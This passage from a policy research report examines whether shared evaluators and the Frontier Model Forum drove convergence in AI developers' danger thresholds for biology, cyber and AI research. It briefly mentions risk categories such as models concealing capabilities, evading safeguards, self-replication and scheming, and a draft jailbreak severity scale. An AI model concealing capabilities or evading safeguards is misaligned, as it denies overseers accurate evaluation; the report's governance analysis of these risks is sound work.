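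France's institute came closest to asking for a pass level. In a separate paper on evaluating with limited resources, it advised evaluators to decide what decision their work will inform and "what results would actually change the next step". An evaluator who followed this advice and published the answers in advance would make an implicit criterion explicit. The advice does not specify what the answers should be for any particular danger.

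### How far the institutes can harmonise thresholds

The institutes are arguably the strongest harmonising force because they combine broad access with public authority. US CAISI has agreements with at least five competing developers and can bring in intelligence and security specialists whom most private evaluators could not consult. UK AISI gives away software that other evaluators and governments use, and helps write the guidance on how to use it. Developers also have some reason to take tests run by their own government more seriously, since that government may later write the rules.

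This argument works well for methods and safeguards but is much weaker for thresholds. A developer can adopt Inspect or fix a jailbreak without changing its framework, and developers are doing both. But the institutes have avoided saying what result would be too dangerous, and their agreements leave the developer free to release a model whatever the institutes find. Their access has also been short. In both 2024 tests, they warned that users would probably find ways to get more out of the models than they had. Audit laws and the White House accord may give outsiders more standing, but neither turns an institute's score into a threshold.

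An institute could plausibly influence a developer without a published limit, because its staff can explain in private which results concern them. This is particularly plausible in biology, where UK AISI withholds its findings. Outsiders would find such influence almost impossible to detect.

The cyber thresholds provide at least a partial check on whether shared testing pulls companies towards a common threshold. Both institutes had tested both companies' models for cyber capabilities since 2024, using the same tasks and comparing the models directly, so any convergence should have appeared there. Instead, OpenAI kept its High and Critical levels, and Anthropic removed cyber operations from its policy.

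## Agreements among developers and among evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic adopted different rules on cyberattacks even though they belonged to an industry body where they could have agreed on common ones. They founded that body, the non-profit Frontier Model Forum, with Google and Microsoft in July 2023, about eight weeks before Anthropic published the first safety framework. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, these six were the only members in mid-2025, so G42 and xAI were not members.

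The claim that developers' thresholds converged "without explicit coordination" is therefore partly wrong. The members have jointly paid for tests, shared them with each other and described a common biological threshold, but they have not published a common level at which a model becomes too dangerous.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their first thresholds between September 2023 and May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* dates the Forum's first brief on the components of a framework to November 2024 and its brief on thresholds to February 2025. These briefs cannot have shaped the first thresholds, although staff of the founding companies may have discussed the subject privately before then.

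At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, though each company could set its own levels. The Forum counted more than a dozen companies that published frameworks after signing. The promise gave them a direct reason to write one, whether or not an evaluator had advised them.

### A common biological threshold without a common level

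The Frontier Model Forum's working group on biology set out to develop "common approaches to capability and risk thresholds", according to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which drew on discussions among members and outside specialists, reported an emerging consensus on one such threshold, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources.

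All six members had already published frameworks with some version of this threshold, so the Forum was mostly describing an agreement that existed. The versions differ in ways that affect when a model would cross:

| Developer | Whom the model helps | Degree of help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A person who is not a subject expert | "Material uplift", enough to produce and deploy a weapon reliably | Other public research and tools |
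| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical background | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | "Significantly assist", with a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties | Not stated in the threshold |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed at complex workflows | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
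| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor | "Significantly lowers the barriers" | Currently available tools |
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools of 2021 |

The Forum does not define "significant", "meaningful" or "material". It acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves how much help is too much, which makes it harder to compare companies, and suggests that they might agree on a meaning later.

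The comparison year can matter as much as the wording. Suppose a novice can complete 10% of the necessary steps with the tools of 2021, 20% with those of 2023, 30% with today's and 45% with a new model. The novice would complete 4.5 times as many steps as with OpenAI's 2021 baseline, 2.25 times as many as with Anthropic's 2023 baseline and 1.5 times as many as with Amazon's baseline of today's tools. If all three took "significant" to mean at least a doubling, the model would cross the threshold at OpenAI and Anthropic but not at Amazon.

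The Forum sees a case for both kinds of baseline and left the choice open. A fixed year keeps a developer from overlooking a growing danger just because ordinary tools improved at the same time. But the year becomes less relevant as the resources available to an attacker change.

The Forum also listed five abilities that may indicate that a model has reached the threshold: generating ideas for a biological threat, helping to acquire materials, helping to design and formulate a weapon, helping to release it, and doing autonomous biological research. The first four closely follow the stages in OpenAI's 2024 trial, for which Gryphon's specialists wrote the tasks. The division into stages in the Forum's text, which six competitors share, may come from that trial, but the Forum does not name a source for its list.

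These abilities have no score. The Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence but says it is still unclear which combination would be conclusive.

### Cyber risk and clauses about competitors

Agreement is looser outside biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) identified three areas of emerging consensus: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour. Every member's framework covered at least two of them, so a company could omit one and still count as part of the consensus.

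The companies also lack a common definition of catastrophe. The Forum describes it as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, and notes that developers have no standard figure. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic sets the level at hundreds of billions of dollars or thousands of lives in a single incident. Anthropic says it had no cyber threshold mainly because it doubted that a cyberattack would cause that much harm. A company using the Forum's lower figure could accept Anthropic's forecasts of damage and still include cyberattacks in its own framework.

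On 13 February 2026 the Forum published a technical report on managing advanced cyber risks in safety frameworks. Anthropic's new policy, which took effect 11 days later, did not mention cyber operations. Forum membership evidently did not oblige a company to keep a category that the other members considered important.

Some developers have tied their obligations to what competitors do. As the Frontier Model Forum described the frameworks in June 2025, OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if another company had released a similarly capable system without comparable protections. It first had to confirm rigorously that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. Google reserved the right to make its adoption of some measures depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

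Under such clauses, companies can become more alike by watching one another, without negotiating. They can also loosen their rules together. The Forum warns of "risk creep", in which each model adds a little risk to what is already available, but not enough to cross a threshold. If every release raised the total risk by 10% and developers objected only to increases of 20% or more, seven releases would nearly double the risk (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95) without any objection.

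As one possible remedy, the Forum mentions that every developer could keep its safety standards at least as strict as those prevailing in the industry, and share enough about its safeguards for others to do the same. This is the closest the report comes to a common level of strictness, but that level would rise or fall with industry practice. The Forum does not ask its members to adopt this approach.

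### How developers shared a virology test

Coordination on tests has gone further. Anthropic writes in the Opus 4.5 system card that SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", the developers' own industry body. Developers that report results on this test therefore did not all discover it independently. The Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* adds that the Forum also supported the test's development through its work with the AI Safety Fund, which gives research grants.

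Anthropic does not name the other laboratories or say when they received the test. Some developers also license tests directly from SecureBio, so the laboratories may not all have received this one through the Forum. Still, the test's spread cannot be attributed solely to developers sharing an evaluator, because they were also working together.

Anthropic's published pass level for this test is the expert baseline from the evaluator's paper, an average score of 22.1% among SecureBio's human experts. Anthropic considers the level reached when a model scores at least that much, provided the evaluator has got the model to perform as well as it can. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 47.7%. This had limited consequences because Anthropic uses the test as evidence about ASL-3, and it had already activated the ASL-3 safeguards for an earlier model. There is no sign that the Forum distributed 22.1% as a limit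 along with the questions, or that another developer treats it as one.

Anthropic used an expert score from SecureBio as a threshold for one test, but treated such a score only as background for another SecureBio test, on creative biology. SecureBio had measured a preliminary expert score of 14% on some of the creative biology questions, and Opus 4.5 scored 52.4% on the test. Anthropic nevertheless considered it unclear what the passing score should be and treated the result as a weak signal.

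The card also says that external partners helped Anthropic identify a lower and an upper threshold for each of six computational biology tasks, which Anthropic built with the firm Faculty.ai. Opus 4.5 crossed the lower threshold on three tasks. Anthropic does not say that another developer used these thresholds, so the case shows that a contractor can influence a threshold, but not that the thresholds spread to other developers.

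Forum members also share the cost of producing new evidence. Besides the virology test, the Forum supported a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, developed by the firm Nemesys Insights. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit concerned with pandemics, funded a large laboratory study of whether AI helps novices. An independent board was to review the results and decide when to release them. If several developers changed their thresholds in response to that study, they would be reacting to evidence they had jointly commissioned.

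### Standards from developers and evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum has also worked on how developers report and commission tests. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three tiers for deciding how widely to share biological test results, because publication could draw attention to methods of attack. The proposal reflects preliminary thinking across the Forum's member companies.

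In an August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum described three uses for outside assessors: checking a developer's own work, testing a model by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. It found that few organisations could do such work rigorously and securely, and that their different methods made results hard to compare. The report covers practices that members used or considered, "rather than prescribed standards", and does not require a company to hire an assessor or act on the findings.

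A month later, the Frontier Model Forum tried to bring these practices into a public standard. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), it asked NIST, the American standards agency, to add an appendix on testing advanced general-purpose models, and pointed to its own four reports on thresholds, capability tests, safeguards and third-party assessments. If NIST followed this advice, companies outside the Forum could adopt its members' methods by following a government document.

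Evaluators have written standards of their own. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers should report chemical and biological benchmark results. Its authors include staff of METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford University, and they consulted 23 experts, some from frontier AI companies.

Under STREAM, a developer explains which threat a test is relevant to and gives an example question and answer. It states the number of questions, how it graded them, which version of the model it tested and what safeguards were active. It reports the uncertainty in the score and describes the human baseline, or explains why it has none. It connects the results to its conclusion about risk and says what evidence would prove that conclusion wrong. It should disclose how long it had to interpret the results before deployment and any notable disagreement about them. If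 details would be dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and including that party's statement in the report.

One STREAM item requires the developer to say which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, but STREAM does not set those levels. A company that regarded 90% on the virology test as harmless would satisfy this item as well as one that became concerned at 22.1%, provided it disclosed the level. McCaslin and colleagues make clear that they are judging the quality of the reporting, not of the tests or conclusions.

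STREAM could still lead developers to accept more similar evidence. A company that has to justify leaving out a human baseline has a reason to include one, and experts' scores are then the obvious comparison. Published pass levels would also be easier for competitors to copy. Greater openness could therefore lead to common levels that STREAM itself does not set.

Independent evaluation organisations have also formed a network. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an invitation to the network's public launch, announces the release of AEF-1, a new standard for independent evaluations. The invitation gives no further detail about the standard, so it does not show that the evaluators agreed on a pass level or what they require of one another.

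Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluators, make a third proposal. They want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, with standards subject to government approval. Their four assurance levels describe how deeply an auditor has examined a company. A higher level would mean that outsiders can trust the findings more, even if the findings are bad.

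Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define their own criteria instead of confirming those the company selected. If several companies hired the same auditor on these terms, that auditor could apply one pass level to all of them. The proposal would thus allow evaluators to harmonise thresholds openly, although it does not specify what any threshold should be.

### Joint commitments in 2026

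In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers embed outside evaluators in their companies, coordinate on the pace of progress and support international cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

These pledges concern access, but an embedded evaluator also needs a standard for deciding what is alarming. If both companies chose the same organisation, its staff could compare internal evidence that competitors do not normally see. ChinaTalk's *Pacing the Frontier*, a discussion among commentators, refers to METR's "monopoly on trust", which might lead both companies to choose METR. The participants doubt that such arrangements would survive without legislation.

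Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. According to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The signatories include xAI, which was not a member of the Forum in mid-2025, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which were.

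An Illinois law, SB 315, will require yearly outside audits when it starts to apply in 2028. Its effect on thresholds will depend on the standard auditors use. If they check each company only against its own framework, a company with a lenient threshold can pass by complying with it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider industry best practice as well, which would put pressure on a company whose threshold was much weaker than the others'.

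Further convergence among the signatories can no longer be described as uncoordinated, because Anthropic and OpenAI have made matching public promises and the accord commits six companies to the same kinds of oversight. If their thresholds became more similar in 2027, either a shared evaluator or the agreements that brought it in might have caused the change. Changes made before these agreements are a better test of the evaluator's effect, although the Forum and the Seoul promise could also have influenced them.

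The Forum has since begun work on a common severity scale for jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft that scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four measures: how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how high or low the others can go. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then. Developers that adopt it would have a common measure for breaches of their safeguards, but a critical rating would not mean that the model had crossed a capability threshold.

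## Did shared evaluators cause the agreement?

METR's survey of twelve published frameworks shows how alike developers' thresholds are. In the December 2025 edition, METR found capability thresholds in nine frameworks, protection for model weights in eleven, and safeguards for deployed models in all twelve. Only eight contain conditions for halting development. METR also lists the harms each framework covers. By a count of that list, eleven cover chemical or biological weapons, ten cover offensive cyber capabilities, and six cover automated AI research.

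The companies agree much less about how much risk is too much. In its March 2025 edition, METR noted that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, well above any company's actual score, so the frameworks must differ a good deal in what they commit to. But all twelve were weak on defining how much risk the company will tolerate, scoring below 25%.

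### Current thresholds side by side

Four of the five developers compared here revised their frameworks after METR's survey. Anthropic's latest version took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) from June. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaces the one METR surveyed. OpenAI still uses its April 2025 levels. Entries marked "2025" use the previous edition's wording.

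| Developer | Biology | Cyber | AI research | Evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training; separately, replacing the rare specialists needed for a novel weapon | None | Replacing the whole research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress | A reasoned argument in a risk report, with no fixed tests |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help to novices. Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model does all the work | High: automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | High: as good as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Internal tests and expert assessments, in the case of GPT-6 Astra |
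| Google DeepMind | 2025: uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | Help with preparing or carrying out an attack | Abilities that could reduce society's capacity to manage AI risks | "Early warning" tests, expert judgement and, for AI research, its own rate of progress |
| Meta | 2025: small groups of low or moderate skill succeed at complex laboratory work | 2025: enabling a catastrophic attack | 2025: none | How far the model advances a threat scenario |
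| xAI | Lower barriers to weapons, with no stated level | Significant disruption of computing systems and infrastructure, with no stated level | None; covers loss of control instead | Benchmarks, expert red-teaming and overall judgement |

The developers agree most closely in the biology column. Four of them describe a model that helps people build a weapon they could not otherwise build, and xAI describes much the same danger without stating a level. The developers agree less at the upper thresholds. Anthropic now asks whether a model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a team with millions of dollars could design and use a weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. OpenAI asks whether a model enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or completes the whole process without people.

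Meta has moved closer to the others. Its 2025 framework set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and its current one sets them by whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one. If three public models all give an attacker the same help, none of them uniquely enables the attack, but each could contribute substantially to it.

In spring 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described a level of AI research capability in terms of a different job. OpenAI's High level, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is an assistant for researchers. Anthropic's lower level at the time, according to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. A model could be a very good assistant long before it could do all of an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic has since replaced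 that level, so the two companies' levels are now less alike.

### Did the evaluator's version come first?

An evaluator cannot have caused a threshold that a developer wrote before the evaluator did any relevant work. The dates best fit evaluator influence in 2023, when ARC Evals advised Anthropic on its policy before either organisation had published, and Gryphon Scientific was already testing models for dangerous biological knowledge.

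Autonomous replication is the clearest case of a harm that METR raised first, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all since given it less weight. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI put self-replication into its new "research" categories in April 2025, along with concealing capabilities and evading safeguards. METR's early attention to replication therefore did not produce a lasting common threshold.

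In biology and cyber, most of the evaluators' documented work came after the thresholds. OpenAI published levels for both in December 2023. Irregular's earliest documented test for one of these developers dates from February 2025, and SecureBio released the Virology Capabilities Test that April. METR's own wording also came later. Its *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies behind the frontier, defines the biological hazard as a model that enables a nontechnical person to acquire or use a weapon, or helps experts develop one of the highest severity. This resembles the two levels at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the framework cites METR's August 2024 survey of existing policies, so METR had already read the developers' versions.

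The template also gives one possible definition of a catastrophe: thousands of deaths, or billions of dollars of damage. The Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic both use higher figures for the damage, though METR's figure would have been an obvious one to copy if METR had been setting the standard.

Publication dates can hide an evaluator's influence or suggest influence that didn't exist. Gryphon may have influenced Anthropic's first biological threshold through unpublished advice. An evaluator that published before a developer may still have had no effect, if the developer would have reached the same view from the same research.

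### Are developers with more shared evaluators more alike?

Accounting researchers have studied a similar question. *Auditor Style and Financial Statement Comparability* (Francis, Pinnuck and Watanabe, 2014) starts from the idea that each large audit firm has its own working rules for applying the accounting standards. Two companies with the same auditor should therefore report more similar earnings than two companies with different auditors, even though all follow the same standards.

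To test this, they paired American companies in the same industry and year, using data from 1987 to 2011. One of their measures was the gap between two companies' accruals, the part of earnings that comes from accounting judgements and not from cash received or paid. In simplified form, the test is:

gap between companies i and j = a + b × (same auditor) + c × (other differences) + error

"Same auditor" is 1 if the pair shares an audit firm and 0 if not. The other differences include size and debt, which could make two companies' accounts differ whoever audited them. The estimated b is negative, which means that sharing an auditor is associated with a smaller gap.

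The same method can be applied roughly to AI developers. Five developers make 10 pairs. For each pair, the table below counts the evaluators that have worked with both or have testing agreements with both. Similarity is the number of risk areas, out of biology, cyber and AI research, that both developers cover or both leave out. The last column repeats this measure using Anthropic's 2025 policy, which METR still counted as covering cyber operations.

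| Pair | Shared evaluators | Areas alike now | Areas alike with Anthropic's 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic and Meta | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic and xAI | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| OpenAI and Meta | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI and xAI | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 2 | 2 | 2 |
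| Google DeepMind and xAI | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta and xAI | 0 | 3 | 3 |

With the current policies, the correlation between shared evaluators and similarity is about −0.09, which is close to zero. With Anthropic's 2025 policy in place of its current one, it is about +0.37. One company's decision about one harm changes four of the ten pairs and reverses the sign of the correlation, so the pairs are far from ten independent observations. METR's twelve frameworks would give 66 pairs but have the same problem, because each company would appear in 11 of them.

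More data would not remove every difficulty. Francis and his co-authors could compare clients of one audit firm with clients of another. METR has almost no rivals in autonomy tests, and Apollo Research has almost none in tests for scheming, so there is no comparison group of developers who use the same kind of evaluator with a different style. The developers with the most evaluators are also among the oldest and largest, and they belong to the same industry forum. Any of these facts could make their policies similar. An auditor also has to sign a company's accounts, so the company has a stronger reason to follow its working rules than a developer has to follow a model evaluator's opinion.

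Individual companies are more informative than the correlation. xAI has the fewest documented ties to the shared evaluators. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI leads on risk assessment, partly because it works with a diverse set of external testers. xAI fell from fourth place overall to seventh and received a failing grade, yet it names much the same harms as OpenAI. A developer can evidently arrive at the usual list of harms with little help from the shared evaluators and without matching its competitors' safety practices.

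G42 points the same way from the other side. METR advised it directly, but its initial list of hazards leaves out autonomy, METR's speciality.

Meta's case is the closest to a before-and-after comparison. Meta published its first framework in February 2025, before its documented work with METR and Apollo in 2026. METR was still quoting Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" in December 2025, so Meta probably changed it at about the time it began working with the two evaluators. An evaluator may have suggested the change. But Californian law began requiring large developers to publish frameworks in January 2026, and Meta could also have read its competitors' policies, so the timing does not show which of these caused the change.

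### Is agreement stronger where tests are shared?

If shared tests produced common thresholds, agreement should be strongest where developers share the most tests. Biology fits this pattern, at least today, because several developers report the same virology test and have similar thresholds. But most of the agreement on the harm predates the test.

Cyber does not fit the idea that shared evaluators caused the agreement. Developers share tests and environments most closely there, yet it is the only area in which one of the three leading developers has no threshold. Google DeepMind also has its own approach to cyber risk. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes studying several high-impact attacks, estimating with specialists what each step costs an attacker, and asking how far AI could lower that cost. A score on a set of hacking challenges does not translate directly into such an estimate.

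For AI research, several developers have used METR's tasks but set their thresholds at different levels. Anthropic and Google DeepMind do now accept similar evidence, since both look at their own rate of progress. Google DeepMind does this because it doesn't expect anyone to work harder than it does at using models for AI research, whereas in other areas it has to allow for outsiders who put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities. Both companies adopted this approach before METR began its long investigation at Anthropic in August 2026, so the investigation cannot explain it.

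None of the shared evaluators in this report specialises in harmful manipulation, but the developers' documents still became more alike on it. Google DeepMind announced a capability level for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). xAI now covers the same harm, and OpenAI gives it a risk tier in its separate governance framework. The most likely explanation is the European code of practice, which includes harmful manipulation, although Google DeepMind attributes its level to its own research on the subject.

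### Do developers read the same result alike?

The clearest evidence of a shared pass criterion would be several developers reacting to the same score in the same way. Something close to a test of this happened in biology in 2025, when four developers went, within about three months, from denying that their models had dangerous biological abilities to saying that their newest models might have them.

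| Developer | First such declaration | Earlier model, and the share of virologists it outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 75% |
| OpenAI | July 2025, ChatGPT agent | o3 (April 2025), 94% |
| Google DeepMind | August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), 81% |
| xAI | August 2025, Grok 4 | – |

Meta made no such declaration in those months. The four declarations came close enough together to suggest a common cause. SecureBio's test is a candidate because all four followed within about four months of its release.

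The models in the last column are evidence against this explanation. If outscoring most experts had been the shared signal, OpenAI would have had reason to declare with o3 and Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but each company waited for a later model. They may not have had SecureBio's results when they released the earlier models, but o3 came out in the same month as the test, and OpenAI did not reclassify it.

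Two other causes could have produced the same cluster of dates. The companies' models were improving at similar rates, so they would have reached similar abilities at about the same time whoever tested them. And after Anthropic made the first declaration, a competitor with an equally capable model would have found it harder to insist that its own was harmless, and would have known that a company could make such a declaration and still release its model.

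The developers also used the virology test differently. xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* of 10 February 2025 gave a score of 15% as an example of a threshold. It listed the experts' average of 22.1% alongside the best language models' score of 35.4%, more than twice the example. The 15% figure appears in a passage about safeguards, so xAI probably meant it as a limit for the released model with its safeguards on. Anthropic later applied the experts' average of 22.1% to what a model could do at its best.

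Two competitors took the same expert baseline from the same evaluator and used it differently. xAI's draft came out about two months before the test's public release, so someone involved in making the test had shared the figure. Dan Hendrycks is an obvious personal link, since he advises xAI on safety and co-authored the test. He also co-authored WMDP, a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge, for which the draft gave 65% as an example threshold.

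xAI did not keep this approach. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, still refers to WMDP and to good practice at the Frontier Model Forum. In the corresponding sentence of the June 2026 version, both references are gone.

Even within a single company, the same result can lead to different responses. Under its current rules, Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind may add safeguards, or it may conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and move the alert threshold.

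### Did developers shape the evaluators?

An evaluator's views could also resemble a developer's policy because the evaluator learned from the developer, as METR did when drafting its example policies. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), the August edition of METR's example framework, lists METR's own survey of developers' policies as its second source, after the European code. A company that adopted the example would therefore be adopting partly what its competitors had already written.

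Google DeepMind acknowledges the exchange in its framework, which it describes as informed by a wider conversation. A footnote links to METR's survey, policy pages from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Forum's reports. Nowhere in the framework does Google DeepMind credit any of them with a particular threshold. Flynn and colleagues thank experts in industry, academia and government in similarly general terms.

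People have carried ideas between evaluators and developers in both directions. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center first housed it, had both worked at OpenAI. Christiano later joined the American AI Safety Institute. Holden Karnofsky worked on responsible scaling policies with METR before he joined Anthropic. These moves can make it hard to tell whether an idea came from an evaluator or a developer, but none of them proves that someone brought a particular threshold with them.

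Developers also influence evaluators by controlling their access. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. An evaluator that can test only what a company offers will know most about the dangers that company already takes seriously. Its threat models may then grow similar to the company's without anyone asking for this.

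There is less evidence that money had an influence. SecureBio takes payments from developers and METR accepts free use of their models, so both have a reason to stay on good terms with them. But there is no documented case of either changing a threat model to please a developer.

Developers also control their own threat models. METR's survey quotes OpenAI's rule that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models behind its thresholds. The quoted rule does not require outside validation. OpenAI may well consult outsiders while drafting, but an evaluator that disagreed with a threat model would have no vote. When OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it attributed the decision to expert assessments and its latest internal evaluations. It did not name the experts in that explanation or say whether they worked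 for an evaluator.

### Rules, imitation and shared professions

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, gives a standard sociological account of why organisations in the same field become alike. It distinguishes three causes: coercive pressure from rules and powerful outsiders, mimetic pressure to copy others under uncertainty, and normative pressure from shared professions. The three often occur together, but they should leave different evidence.

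If pressure from rules caused the agreement, companies should change their frameworks at about the time a rule arrives and use the rule's categories, whether or not they share an evaluator. xAI's current framework fits this very well. It covers weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and xAI says in the footnotes that the framework follows the European code. OpenAI's governance framework has risk tiers for the same four areas, and the two companies share hardly any evaluators.

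The effect is strongest in documents that companies write for regulators. Anthropic deliberately keeps its scaling policy narrower than the law and covers further legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from its governance framework. Comparing compliance documents could therefore show considerably more agreement than the table of thresholds above.

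Williams and Freund point out, though, that the developers' frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the European rules. ARC Evals helped Anthropic write the first of those frameworks. ARC Evals may therefore have influenced xAI indirectly, through a policy that became a model for regulators, without ever testing an xAI system.

If companies imitated one another, later texts should repeat earlier ones, including details that no rule or danger requires. xAI's June 2026 framework repeats wording from Google DeepMind's April framework. Both companies say their documents represent "our current understanding and approach of how severe frontier AI risks may be anticipated". "Approach of how" is awkward English, and two companies are unlikely to have written it independently. Both also say, in nearly the same words, that they may change their approach as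 they gain experience and insights, and xAI defines harmful manipulation almost exactly as Google DeepMind does. xAI could have taken all of this from a public document without an evaluator being involved.

Anthropic says that risk governance should be "exportable" and that it had hoped since its first policy to offer an example for other companies. Under its own rules, if a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. Google DeepMind considers other companies' protections when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. These rules make safeguards more alike, and may make them weaker as well as stronger, but they do not set capability thresholds.

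Shared professions should produce a less visible kind of agreement. People with the same training, who attend the same workshops and move between the same few employers, should ask the same questions and trust the same kinds of evidence, even at companies that have never copied one another's policies. Most of the influence a shared evaluator could have is of this kind. Using expert baselines, running trials that compare people with and without a model, and measuring difficulty in hours of skilled work all look like professional habits. Evaluators and developers share these habits, so they are poor evidence that one group taught them to the other.

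The professional explanation also fits poorly with cyber and scheming, where developers consult many of the same specialists but still disagree about what belongs in a framework.

### How strong the evidence is for each channel

In the grades below, "documented" means a participant has acknowledged the influence or a published document records it. "Plausible" means the dates and contacts allow it, but another cause would explain the result about as well. "Unsupported" means there is no record of it. An unsupported channel may still exist, because confidentiality could hide some cases, particularly private advice about scores.

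| Channel | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policy structure from METR to Anthropic and G42 | Documented | Both companies acknowledge the help |
| Policy structure from METR directly to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | Plausible | METR's proposals were public, but so was Anthropic's policy |
| Threat models from evaluators to several developers | Plausible | Gryphon and METR worked with several of them, but developers also describe their own threat modelling |
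| Tests and test environments | Documented | Competitors report the same tests and had incidents in the same environment |
| SecureBio's expert score as a reference point | Documented for Anthropic and xAI | Both printed the 22.1% |
| A common pass level carried by an evaluator | Unsupported | The two companies used that score differently, and others published no level |
| Common capability levels caused by an evaluator | Unsupported | Levels differ in AI research, and Anthropic has none for cyber |
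| Developers' policies shaping METR's templates | Documented | METR names its survey of those policies as a source |
| Funding or access shaping evaluators' threat models | Plausible | Developers control access and pay for some work, but there is no recorded case |
| European rules shaping the harms xAI covers | Documented | xAI cites the code of practice |
| xAI imitating Google DeepMind's text | Plausible, with strong textual evidence | Several passages are nearly identical, but xAI does not credit Google DeepMind |
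| Staff movement carrying a particular threshold | Plausible | Several people have worked on both sides, but nobody has traced a level to one of them |
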